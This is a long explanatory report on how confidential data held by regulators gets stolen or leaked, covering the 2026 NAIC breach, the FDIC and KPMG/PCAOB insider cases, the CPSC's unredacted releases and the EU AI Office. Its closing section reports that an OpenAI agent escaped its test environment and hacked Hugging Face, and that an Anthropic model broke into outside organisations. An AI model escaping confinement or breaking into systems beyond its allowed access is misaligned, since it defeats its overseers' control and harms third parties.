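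The GAO recommended that CISA offer plants a voluntary way to vet their workers. DHS refused in August 2026, partly because sensitive personal information is difficult to collect and protect. It did not cite the 2024 intrusion as a reason. The old vetting scheme had found that 13 of roughly 500,000 people were on the watchlist.

Plants can still ask CISA for security advice through ChemLock, a voluntary programme, but the agency cut most of its on-site assessments after losing staff in 2025. Coyle found that CISA had not extended the old secrecy rules to the information plants share through ChemLock and had no secure system like CSAT to hold it.

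## The 2026 theft from the US insurance regulators' shared data store

In June 2026 intruders used a zero-day in another commercial product to steal data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which runs shared systems for the insurance regulators of the US states. The NAIC was using its data every day to grade the investments of American insurers, whereas CISA could take its chemical security system offline with little disruption because the programme behind it had lapsed. After the theft some credit rating agencies stopped sending ratings to the NAIC, and for two months it could not issue new grades that depended on them.

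### What the NAIC does for the states

In the United States, the states do most insurance regulation. Their chief insurance regulators run the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit. The NAIC drafts model laws, coordinates policy and collects data that each state would otherwise have to collect itself, but it cannot license or punish insurers. Its systems connect all 50 state insurance departments with thousands of insurers, according to InsureReinsure (2026), a site of the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

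Insurers invest their customers' premiums, mostly in bonds, and must hold capital in case the investments lose value. How much capital they need depends partly on each investment's "designation", a grade of its credit risk from 1 (the safest) to 6 (in or near default). The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office reviews some investments itself. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) explains that regulators also rely on ratings from private agencies.

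In 2004 the NAIC exempted bonds from this review if they had a current rating from a recognised agency. It now converts the rating into the equivalent designation, so a bond rated BBB+ gets a 2.A. The agencies send feeds of rating symbols, each with an identifier for the security, and insurers look up the designations in a NAIC system called AVS+.

Some of the ratings are confidential "private letter ratings", which typically only the issuer and a select group of investors see. Regulators have become more interested in these ratings because life insurers are buying more assets that are hard to sell. Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026) reports that such assets made up 20% of their fixed-income holdings at the end of 2025. That figure covers unrated securities and those without an observable market price, as well as those with private letter ratings.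 Sellers writes in *3.1TB of NAIC data dumped on to the dark web* that some analysts suspect insurers of using generous ratings to reduce the capital they must hold.

### From an accounting program to the stored ratings

The NAIC used Oracle PeopleSoft, a suite of business software, mainly for its internal financial reporting. A flaw in PeopleSoft let attackers run commands on a server remotely without logging in. Hackers exploited it between 27 May and 9 June, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the security firm Mandiant warned more than 100 organisations that they might be victims. Oracle did not publish its advisory until 10 June, according to *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach* (Recamara, 2026).

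The NAIC detected the intrusion on or about 11 June. It has not said what alerted it or when the intruder got in. If the dates of the wider campaign apply, the intruder had access for between two and 15 days before the NAIC noticed.

The intruder found information in PeopleSoft that gave temporary access to "certain data storage areas", according to updates the NAIC (2026) posted on its website. InsureReinsure describes this information as credentials, a term that covers passwords and access keys. The intruder used the zero-day to get into the accounting program, but that doesn't explain why the program contained the means to open a store of confidential ratings. If the NAIC had kept the credentials elsewhere, or limited which machines could use them, the intruder might have taken little more than the NAIC's own accounting records.

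The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which represents policyholder-owned insurers, accused the NAIC of failing to separate its sensitive systems from one another. *NAIC criticized over network flaws and communication after cyberattack* (Hilton, 2026) quotes the letter, which NAMIC sent before the NAIC had explained the intruder's route. The NAIC's later explanation supports part of the criticism. However, the NAIC found that the intruder had not reached its main filing systems, the state departments' systems or insurers' confidential capital figures, so at least some of the barriers between systems seem to have worked.

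### Fifteen days before KBRA knew

The NAIC issued its first public notice on 17 June, six days after it detected the intrusion, and said it could not yet confirm the scope. On 18 June the extortion group ShinyHunters named the NAIC on its leak site. The group had given the NAIC until 22 June to make contact, and Sellers reports that the NAIC did not pay. On 23 June the NAIC announced that the stolen material included data from rating agencies. Two days later it confirmed that the group had published the data.

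One of the agencies, KBRA, learned on 26 June that its unpublished ratings were in the stolen data and already online. In a statement that day, KBRA (2026) complained that the delay since 11 June had limited its ability to assess the damage and to inform clients and regulators. It said that the NAIC had required it to submit the ratings, that it had sent them securely, and that nobody had breached its own systems.

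The NAIC had told agencies about the intrusion earlier, since some had paused their feeds by 18 June. Working out whose files the intruder had copied takes longer, and a hasty list might have been wrong. But by 23 June the NAIC knew enough to announce that rating data was involved. It could have told each agency then to assume that its confidential ratings had been stolen, and corrected this later if necessary.

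The NAIC's public updates of 23 and 26 June referred to "rating determinations of insurer investments" but did not mention that some were confidential, which mattered most to the rating agencies. It first said so on 2 July, six days after KBRA had announced it.

Insurers had similar complaints. NAMIC wrote that the NAIC had only posted a notice on its website and seemed to have sent no direct alert. The NAIC later said it had been in touch with companies' cybersecurity and government relations staff throughout. The American Council of Life Insurers thanked the NAIC for its engagement, so some insurers may have heard more than others.

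### What ShinyHunters claimed and what it took back

ShinyHunters first claimed to have more than 105,000 files totalling 3.1 terabytes, with 2.1 million documents that insurers had filed with regulators, according to SecurityWeek's *Insurance Regulators Group NAIC Hit in Oracle PeopleSoft Hack*. *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online* (Hemenway, 2026) lists five NAIC platforms from which the group also claimed to have material. One was the system insurers use to send proposed prices and policy wording to the states. For an insurer, the theft of unpublished pricing material would have been far worse than the theft of its published accounts.

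The NAIC replied on 23 June that it did not believe ShinyHunters had as much data as it claimed. The group conceded this on 25 June, blaming an analytical error and "an AI-generated misinterpretation of the underlying data". It cut the number of filings to about an eighth of its original figure and stopped mentioning the five platforms, but did not reduce the total of 3.1 terabytes.

The table compares the corrected claim, as Sellers describes it, with the NAIC's findings up to 2 July.

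| Material | ShinyHunters' corrected claim | NAIC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' filings | More than 264,000 PDFs from 2017 to 2024, plus annual and quarterly statements | Financial statements that were already public |
| Rating agencies' data | About 45,000 files from at least eight agencies | Public ratings and confidential private ratings, but not the reports that justify them |
| Customer records | About 2,000 orders with names, email addresses and payment transaction identifiers | No evidence of access to personal or payment data |
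| Technical files | Server logs, cloud configuration files and scripts containing credentials | Routine material such as outdated logs and configuration information |

The correction makes the NAIC's account more believable, because an extortion group wants its victim to fear the worst and has little reason to admit that it took less than it said. But the correction is little evidence of the group's honesty, since the deadline had passed and anyone who downloaded the files could now count them. The corrected figures of 264,000 documents in 105,000 files are consistent only if many of the files contain several documents, which they probably do, given their average size of about 30 megabytes.

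The volume of stolen data was a poor guide to the harm. Anyone could already get the financial statements from state websites or buy them from the NAIC. The confidential information was in a list of rating symbols and identifiers, which takes up very little space.

The NAIC said that the rating data did not reveal any insurer's portfolio, even in combination with the investment schedules that insurers publish. Those schedules already list an insurer's bonds by identifier, so matching the two lists would reveal a bond's private rating, not a secret holding. KBRA said that the stolen data did not include the names of issuers, but the schedules also describe the bonds, so the same match could help identify the issuers. Losing the reports that justify the ratings would have been more serious, because they explain an agency's reasoning about a private borrower. No public report appears to link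 the stolen ratings to a fraud or a trade.

ShinyHunters claims to have customers' names and email addresses, but the NAIC says there is no evidence that anyone accessed personal data. The technical files also remain in dispute. Sellers argues that even outdated configuration files can help an attacker plan a second intrusion, which is a fair point if the systems are still arranged the same way. The NAIC hired an outside consultant to compare the published files with its own analysis, but does not appear to have published the consultant's results. It stopped updating its incident page on 13 October.

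### Two months without new designations from ratings

Moody's told Cybersecurity Dive that it had suspended its data feed "out of an abundance of caution". KBRA also suspended its feed, much as several large banks had stopped sending files to the OCC the year before. Fitch confirmed that the theft had affected some of its data, while AM Best said none of its non-public information was involved.

The rating agencies could stop sending data more easily than a drug maker or a bank could, because they are supervised by the SEC, not the NAIC. The NAIC requires the feeds only so that it can turn the agencies' ratings into designations. Its obvious sanction would have been to stop accepting an agency's ratings, but that would have hurt the insurers that owned the bonds the agency had rated.

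The NAIC's suppliers no longer trusted it with their data, and without their feeds it could not tell whether a rating had changed. From 18 June it stopped assigning designations based on agencies' ratings, both public and private, but designations from its own analysts were unaffected. The intruder had not damaged the conversion process, and the NAIC reported on 26 June that nearly all its other operations were back to normal.

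Insurers still had to report their position as of 30 June, the end of the second quarter, by 15 August. As a stopgap, the NAIC based the designations for those reports on the ratings it held on 17 June, the last day before the suspension. It told insurers that they could use these designations and that their reports should not be late.

This worked for most purposes because few ratings change in two weeks. But if an agency downgraded a bond between 17 and 30 June, the insurer could still report the earlier, higher grade and hold less capital against the bond. A security first rated after 17 June could not get a designation this way. The frozen ratings would have been less reliable if the NAIC had needed them for the third quarter.

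The agencies had restored the main feeds by 6 August, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). The NAIC took AVS+ offline on 7 August for maintenance and data processing. It resumed publication on 17 August, 60 days after the suspension began and two days after the quarterly reports were due.

Insurers must file yearly updates of private ratings and the reports that support them, and a security whose documents arrive late loses its exemption from staff review. On 13 August a committee of state regulators also extended these deadlines by the length of the outage. Charles Therriault, the head of the Securities Valuation Office, told the committee that there was a "significant backlog" and that his staff would clear it by the end of the year.

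### What the agencies wanted before they returned

On 23 June the NAIC promised the agencies third-party verification that its systems were secure, and by 26 June it said it had given them such assurances. KBRA would not resume its feed until the NAIC had satisfactorily resolved the security problems and KBRA understood what would prevent another theft.

The main feeds were not fully restored until almost six weeks after the NAIC gave its assurances. The agencies may have found the first assurances inadequate or needed that long for their own checks. Neither the NAIC nor the agencies appear to have published what led to the full restoration, so other regulators cannot copy it.

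The breach also complicated a plan to collect more data from the rating agencies. In May 2026 the NAIC had proposed a "due diligence framework" to test whether different agencies' ratings represent the same risk. At a meeting on 12 August, Moody's asked for clear rules on who could see, use and share confidential data, and KBRA wanted more information about how the NAIC would protect it. The Structured Finance Association, a trade group, also called for strong safeguards. The NAIC said that the intruder had not taken the data agencies had already supplied for the project. The working group in charge ordered a revised version of the framework.

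### One store for 50 regulators

After the breach, NAMIC called for a study of the "concentration risk" in the NAIC's holdings, meaning the danger of keeping so much data in one organisation. Mitchell Williams' *The NAIC Data Breach* (2026) likewise treats the disruption as evidence of how much the industry depends on the NAIC's systems. Regulators in every state lost the same source of new designations at once, even though the intruder did not touch any state department's computers.

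Splitting up the store would not obviously make the ratings safer. If each agency had to send its confidential ratings to 50 departments, thieves could steal them from any of 50 places, and some small departments would struggle to match the NAIC's defences. A shared store makes more sense if the operator separates the datasets, so that one set of stolen credentials does not give access to several. The operator also needs a way to keep working when a supplier withdraws. The NAIC had to improvise one, and its solution depended on the suspension starting less than two weeks before the end of a quarter.

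The NAIC's legal status gives submitters less protection than they have at a federal agency. Its employees are not federal officials, so the Trade Secrets Act does not cover them, and the NAIC is not subject to the federal law that made the OCC and CISA notify Congress of their major incidents. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that the NAIC is also exempt from the financial disclosures that most American non-profits must file and from the procedures that bind government rule-makers. The institute opposes the NAIC's plans for rating agencies and had a motive to play up the breach, but the gap in accountability is real. The NAIC did publish a fairly detailed account within two weeks of detecting the intrusion, whereas CISA took almost five months to write to the chemical plants.

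## Leaks by regulators' own staff and releases by mistake

A regulator's own staff can often open confidential files without the software flaw and stored credentials that the NAIC intruders needed to reach the confidential ratings. In 2015 an employee of the FDIC, one of the US bank regulators, left the agency with parts of several banks' confidential plans. From 2015 to 2017, employees of the US audit regulator passed its secret inspection lists to the accounting firm KPMG. Prosecutors won convictions in both cases but later lost them because the courts came to doubt that a regulator's confidential information is property. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sent out manufacturers' data by accident for more than a year.

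### Living wills on a USB drive

The FDIC insures bank deposits and deals with failed banks. A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis requires the largest financial companies to send the FDIC "resolution plans", or living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without destabilising the financial system. A plan can list a company's critical suppliers, the locations of its data centres and its likely weaknesses in a crisis.

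Allison Aytes was a senior employee in the New York branch of the FDIC office that handled banks' living wills. In August 2015 she used her office computer to apply for jobs at banks that had filed them. The day after one bank contacted her about a position, she printed information from its living will. She resigned on 16 September and copied living wills to USB drives on her last day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*.

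The FDIC's inspector general examined the case in *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016). Aytes had copied the summary and main strategy section of three plans. Law enforcement officers recovered the files, along with a printed summary of a fourth plan. After resigning, she had interviewed with two of the four companies whose plans she took.

The FDIC noticed the copying on 29 September, 13 days after Aytes resigned, through software that monitors how staff move sensitive data. The agency had changed the software only that month to detect downloads to portable drives, according to American Banker's *Former FDIC analyst found guilty of stealing living will data*, so it might never have discovered the copying if she had left in the summer.

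In 2013 the FDIC set up a block on portable drives for staff with access to living wills, and that November it added Aytes to the blocked group, which should have prevented the copying. But her computer ran a version of the security software with a flaw that sometimes let users copy files anyway, and the agency's technicians concluded that she may have copied the files this way. The FDIC had no procedure for checking that the block worked. The office's information security manager had left in April 2014, and someone from another division was covering the job part-time.

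### The warnings about Aytes

Aytes could view, download and print the living wills of every large institution until the day she left, even though her managers had warned her in writing in January 2015, put her on a formal improvement plan in June and suspended her for five days in July. She had also sent unencrypted sensitive information to two personal email accounts and refused to accept that this broke the rules. Her background check had found serious money problems, but for privacy reasons the personnel department did not tell her office.

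Officials told the auditors that restricting her access or watching her more closely could have exposed the FDIC to a claim of unfair treatment. That legal risk was real, and many people who have debts and trouble with their managers never steal anything. The emails to personal accounts were a better reason to act because they involved how she handled confidential files. FDIC OIG recommended a formal insider threat programme, in which personnel, legal and security staff share information and follow a set process for extra monitoring. The FDIC had started to build one, but the work stalled after the officer hired to help run it left in August 2015.

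The auditors checked seven controls that should have applied to Aytes and found that only the block on portable drives had failed. The other six included confidentiality agreements, security training and a declaration when she left that she would take no sensitive information about banks. The declaration might be a useful reminder for an honest employee, but it would not stop someone who had decided to lie.

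The office also could not tell who held copies of the plans. Staff could print them or save them outside the official database, and the database did not log downloads started from within programs such as Word. After the theft, the office limited each employee to the plans needed for their work, reviewed access monthly and checked for unusual printing weekly. The FDIC banned most copying to portable drives in March 2016, but about 6% of its network accounts still had permission that June.

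### Other departures from the FDIC

Aytes was one of eight departing employees who improperly took sensitive information in late 2015 and early 2016, according to FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents*. The other seven cases involved personal data such as Social Security numbers. American Banker reports that one departing employee in Florida took information on 40,000 people, and that a congressional committee found the FDIC had put the number at 10,000.

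In 2017 the FDIC's inspector general reviewed how the agency checked people before they left. The agency often searched a leaver's network activity only after the person had gone, and it relied heavily on leavers' own answers about how they had handled files. FDIC OIG's *Controls over Separating Personnel's Access to Sensitive Information Summary* found that in 20 of 49 sampled cases, the records official had not reviewed an employee's answers before the employee left. Records officials signed off contractors' answers in time in only 6% of sampled cases.

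A check after departure can still help recover files, as it did with Aytes. But by then the former employee may have copied them again or shown them to a new employer.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It selects some of a firm's audits and looks for failings in the workpapers, the records of what the auditors tested and why they reached their conclusions. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, so the firm cannot prepare only the audits that inspectors will see.

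KPMG needed better inspection results after PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in the 2013 round and the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, criticised the firm's performance. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes what the firm's senior staff did next.

KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied inspection files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, colleagues asked him about the coming inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from.

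Sweet soon gave KPMG the 2015 list. KPMG had already locked nearly all the relevant workpapers, so it could change little, but it used the list to coach partners on inspectors' likely questions. Sweet also passed the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in 2016.

Some of Sweet's files concerned another audit firm. Sweet sent the PCAOB's confidential comments on that firm's audit of a Spanish bank to a KPMG partner who was competing for a different Spanish bank's business. The other firm had done nothing wrong in letting inspectors see its work, but the partner was using their criticisms to prepare a sales pitch.

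### What the 2016 list was worth

Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector and a friend of Sweet's, sent him confidential information while he was urging KPMG to hire her. She joined the firm in August 2015. Their next source was Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was angry at missing a promotion. On 28 March 2016 he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect.

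KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies' accounts, but the rules gave auditors 45 days to finish assembling their workpapers. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files for seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. To hide the reason, a partner told the teams that the reviews were part of routine work on 35 bank audits. The changes could make an audit look better to an inspector but came too late to help investors who had relied on the published opinion.

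Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked the money that banks set aside for loans that may go bad. In 2016 they made no such general criticisms and singled out two of the reviewed audits as examples of good work. When the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits to replace the compromised ones and found deficiencies in this area in six. The replacement sample was small and the banks were different, but the contrast suggests that the list had hidden a continuing problem.

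Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement at the SEC, called the scheme "literally stealing the exam" in SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). (A developer that got hold of a regulator's secret test questions for an AI model could prepare in much the same way.)

In February 2017 Wada passed on what Holder took to be the final list for that year, with 47 companies. This list was more useful than the 2016 one because KPMG was still carrying out the audits. But when Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant workpapers. The PCAOB's own systems apparently had not detected the leak in nearly two years.

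### The penalties and the lost convictions

KPMG paid $50 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams, so the full amount can't be attributed to the leak. The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

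Six people faced criminal charges. Sweet, Holder and the KPMG partners Thomas Whittle and David Britt pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

In July 2023 the prosecutors asked the federal appeals court in New York to send the case back so that they could drop it. In their request, filed with the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, they conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were "property", as the wire fraud law requires. The court sent the case back that December, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

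The four who had pleaded guilty then had their convictions set aside too. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder was the last, in March 2024, after serving eight months in prison. She had also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the SEC, a charge that did not depend on the meaning of property. The judge vacated that conviction as well, because he thought it unjust to leave her worse off than her co-defendants for pleading guilty.

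Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that most of the six lost or surrendered their accounting licences. The United States also deported Britt to Australia because of his guilty plea.

### Whether a regulator's secrets are property

United States v. Blaszczak, the ruling that undid the KPMG case, concerned the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The agency's payment rates can move healthcare companies' share prices. Prosecutors alleged that an employee told a former colleague, David Blaszczak, about planned changes to these rates. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at a hedge fund, who bet against companies that the changes would hurt. A jury convicted the four defendants of wire fraud and of converting government property to their own use.

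In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2019), a Second Circuit panel upheld the convictions, treating the agency's plans as property partly because the agency had spent time and resources producing them and keeping them secret. The judge in the KPMG case had reasoned similarly when he refused to dismiss the charges.

In 2020 the Supreme Court decided Kelly v. United States, about New Jersey officials who had closed traffic lanes at a bridge to punish a local mayor. The Court held that a scheme to change a regulatory decision is not a scheme to take the government's property. The officials had wasted public employees' time, but only as a side effect of the scheme. The Court then told the appeals court to reconsider Blaszczak.

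By then the Justice Department had changed its position and accepted that confidential government information must typically have economic value in the government's own hands to count as property. The Second Circuit adopted this reading by two votes to one in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). *Second Circuit Opines on Scope of Supreme Court's Kelly Precedent* (Baker, 2023) explains that the court saw the planned rates as an exercise of regulatory power, and that leaking them early had "no direct impact" on public funds. The hedge fund's gains did not matter, because the court was considering the information's value to the agency.

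The court had to distinguish an older case, in which a buyer sought the drug enforcement agency's records on its informants. The court accepted that those records were a "thing of value", because the agency needed them for its investigations, which their theft would disrupt.

The inspection lists seem more like the informant records than the Medicare rates. After the leak, the PCAOB could still set any policy, but it could no longer use those inspections to judge KPMG and had to carry out ten more. No appeals court ruled on this argument because the prosecutors gave it up, telling the Second Circuit that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power.

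The same change in position led the government to withdraw its appeal in the FDIC case, according to the prosecutors' KPMG filing. A jury had convicted Aytes in December 2018 on two counts of stealing government property. Prosecutors would have needed to appeal only if the trial judge had ruled against them after the verdict, so her conviction evidently did not stand, at least not in full.

Judge Richard Sullivan, who dissented in 2022, wrote that the only winners were "sophisticated insiders". The ruling makes one kind of prosecution harder, but it concerned an agency's own plans, and a drug formula or an unpublished earnings report belongs to the firm that submitted it. The Supreme Court held in Carpenter v. United States (1987) that a business's confidential information can be its property, so prosecutors could try to treat the firm as the victim, as they did in the EDGAR indictment. They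 could also use the separate laws on trade secrets and insider trading.

That approach has limits too. *United States v. Chastain* (2025) concerned an employee of an online marketplace who had traded on inside knowledge. The Second Circuit held that confidential business information is not property under the wire fraud law if it has no commercial value to the business, according to vLex's *Recent Developments In The Law Of Federal Property Fraud*. A drug formula would easily pass that test, but a bank's list of its own weaknesses might not, even though its theft could harm its owner more.

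### The CPSC's unredacted files

The CPSC collects reports of injuries and deaths linked to consumer products. A US law known as section 6(b) generally requires the commission to notify a manufacturer and give it time to object before releasing information that identifies the company. The commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, since many reports come from people who have not tested the product.

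A unit called the Clearinghouse answers requests for this data from researchers, lawyers and journalists. Between December 2017 and March 2019, its staff sent out files without removing everything they should have. Senate Commerce Committee staff, who investigated, reported that the files disclosed information about 10,900 manufacturers and 30,000 consumers, both approximate figures, to 29 recipients. The consumers' details included street addresses, ages and sexes. The investigators blamed poor training, weak management and poorly implemented software.

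This was a clerical failure repeated over many months. The people preparing the files had to remember to remove the protected fields, and nobody reliably checked the files before release. Once the commission discovered the problem, it asked recipients to return or destroy the data and began notifying the companies. Its inspector general later concluded that the releases had gone on longer and involved more data than the commission had estimated.

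Asking for the data back could not undo the disclosure, as with the Unithroid recipe that the FDA posted online in 2000. A recipient who deleted a file would still remember what was in it.

### When staff apply to the firms they oversee

The four regulatory employees in the FDIC and KPMG cases had all moved, or reportedly wanted to move, to a company their agency oversaw. That gave them a motive to take information and a recipient who knew its value. Regulators cannot simply forbid such moves, because they need people who understand banking or auditing, and fewer of those people would join if they could never return to the industry.

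The riskiest period probably begins when an employee applies for a job, well before they resign. Aytes printed a bank's plan within a day of hearing from that bank. The FDIC asked staff to declare conflicts of interest and withheld the relevant plans from those who did, but Aytes had declared none. An agency could require staff to report any contact about a job with a firm they oversee, and suspend their access to that firm's files the same day. Some staff would still hide the contact, but an agency can punish a failure to report more easily than it can prove theft.

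The hiring firm can also help prevent leaks. KPMG could have kept Sweet away from inspections of the firm for a year or two and asked him to confirm that he had brought nothing with him. Instead, it put him in the group that dealt with those inspections, under partners who wanted better results.

### What would have stopped each loss

A working block on portable drives would have stopped Aytes from copying the three plans the way she did, and probably Sweet from filling his hard drive. But it would not have stopped Aytes from walking out with a printed summary, or Wada from reading names over the phone. To stop Wada, the PCAOB would have had to keep the list from him. He was assigned to a different audit firm when he leaked the 2016 list, so he probably had no need to know which KPMG audits his colleagues had chosen.

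The PCAOB could also have made the list less useful by choosing which audits to inspect only after KPMG had locked its workpapers. Wada would then have had nothing to leak in March 2016 that could help the firm alter them. KPMG has since cut the time for completing its workpapers from 45 days to two business days, which has much the same effect. Neither change would prevent a firm from coaching its staff on inspectors' questions, and choosing audits later would give inspectors less time to plan.

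CPSC staff released the data by mistake, so monitoring for disloyal employees would not have helped. The commission needed software that left out protected fields by default, and a second person to check each file before it went out. It could also have searched a sample of outgoing files for manufacturers' names, which might have caught the mistake within weeks.

### Leaks in the public interest

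Some people leak because they think their agency is hiding a danger, and defence lawyers in the Blaszczak case worried about how a broad fraud law would affect such leakers. Neiman, Werle and Lewis, in *United States v. Blaszczak*, a brief for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), warned against giving the government "an all-purpose tool for prosecuting leaks". NACDL's later brief, also titled *United States v. Blaszczak*, argued that treating information as property because an agency labels it confidential turns the fraud and theft laws into "official-secrets acts". Under the court's 2019 reasoning, an official who gave a newspaper proof of a cover-up might have faced the same theft charge as one who tipped off a hedge fund.

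The CPSC's mistake is the best evidence that such disclosures can do good. The magazine Consumer Reports received the unredacted files and used them to investigate the Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price. In early April 2019 the commission and the company issued a warning that mentioned ten deaths. A few days later the magazine reported at least 32, and within the same week Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers. The commission released the data by accident, but an employee who had done so deliberately would have had a strong defence, because parents were still putting babies in the sleepers and the law made it slow for the commission to tell them what it knew.

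US law protects some deliberate leaks. Federal employees may generally disclose evidence of wrongdoing or of a specific danger to public safety, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure. In Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights. It ruled for him because the secrecy rule he had broken was an agency regulation, not a statute. Statutes often protect firms' submissions, so an employee who leaks them to the press runs a greater risk, but can still take them to an inspector general.

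The main argument against public-interest leaks is that the leaker decides alone, usually after seeing only part of the file, and nobody can reverse the decision. An examiner who publishes a bank's weaknesses to shame a timid regulator could start a run that ruins the depositors the examiner wanted to protect. The firm cannot correct errors before publication, and injury reports do contain errors. Other firms may also give inspectors less information, as several banks did after the OCC breach, and the regulator could then miss the next danger.

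That argument is convincing for documents whose publication would cause harm, such as a chemical plant's security plan, but much weaker for a product that is killing people, because the public can protect itself once it knows. Even then, a leaker rarely needs to release everything. The Rock 'n Play investigation depended on the product's name and the number of deaths, while the CPSC's files also exposed information about thousands of unrelated companies and the home addresses of people who had reported injuries. An employee in that position should normally go to the inspector general or Congress first, but that advice is weak if babies may die during the inquiry.

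## The 2026 cyberattack on the European Commission, home of the EU AI Office

Frontier AI developers send confidential material about their models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. In October 2026, less than three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission detected an attack on its systems by people using an AI tool. It has confirmed that the attackers took names and email addresses from a training website. There is no public evidence that they accessed anything AI developers had submitted, but the investigation was still running in late November.

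### What developers send the AI Office

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, how the company trained it, where the data came from and how much computing power the training used. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to test for dangers and reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's examples of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), include "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offense".

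Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, promise more detail. They give the AI Office a "model report" by the time they release a model with systemic risk. It includes the results of their risk tests, how they ran them, samples of the model's output, the safeguards and the limits of those safeguards. The report is unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. Signatories also promise a first incident report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

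The AI Office can ask for further documents and information under Article 91. A company that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine a model itself and ask for the source code. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", 2026).

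The AI Office also receives material from people outside the developers' compliance departments. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A stolen whistleblower file could expose an employee as well as a company's secrets.

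The AI Office may soon hold more confidential information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups and several researchers have asked EU leaders for the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They object that the strictest duties now depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

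The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the recipients, adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

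Two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, were under particular scrutiny. Over the summer an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in a news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. The Commission therefore held unpublished incident information before its enforcement powers began.

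*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests belonged to the August round or followed it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies in her October speeches. She said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

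In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

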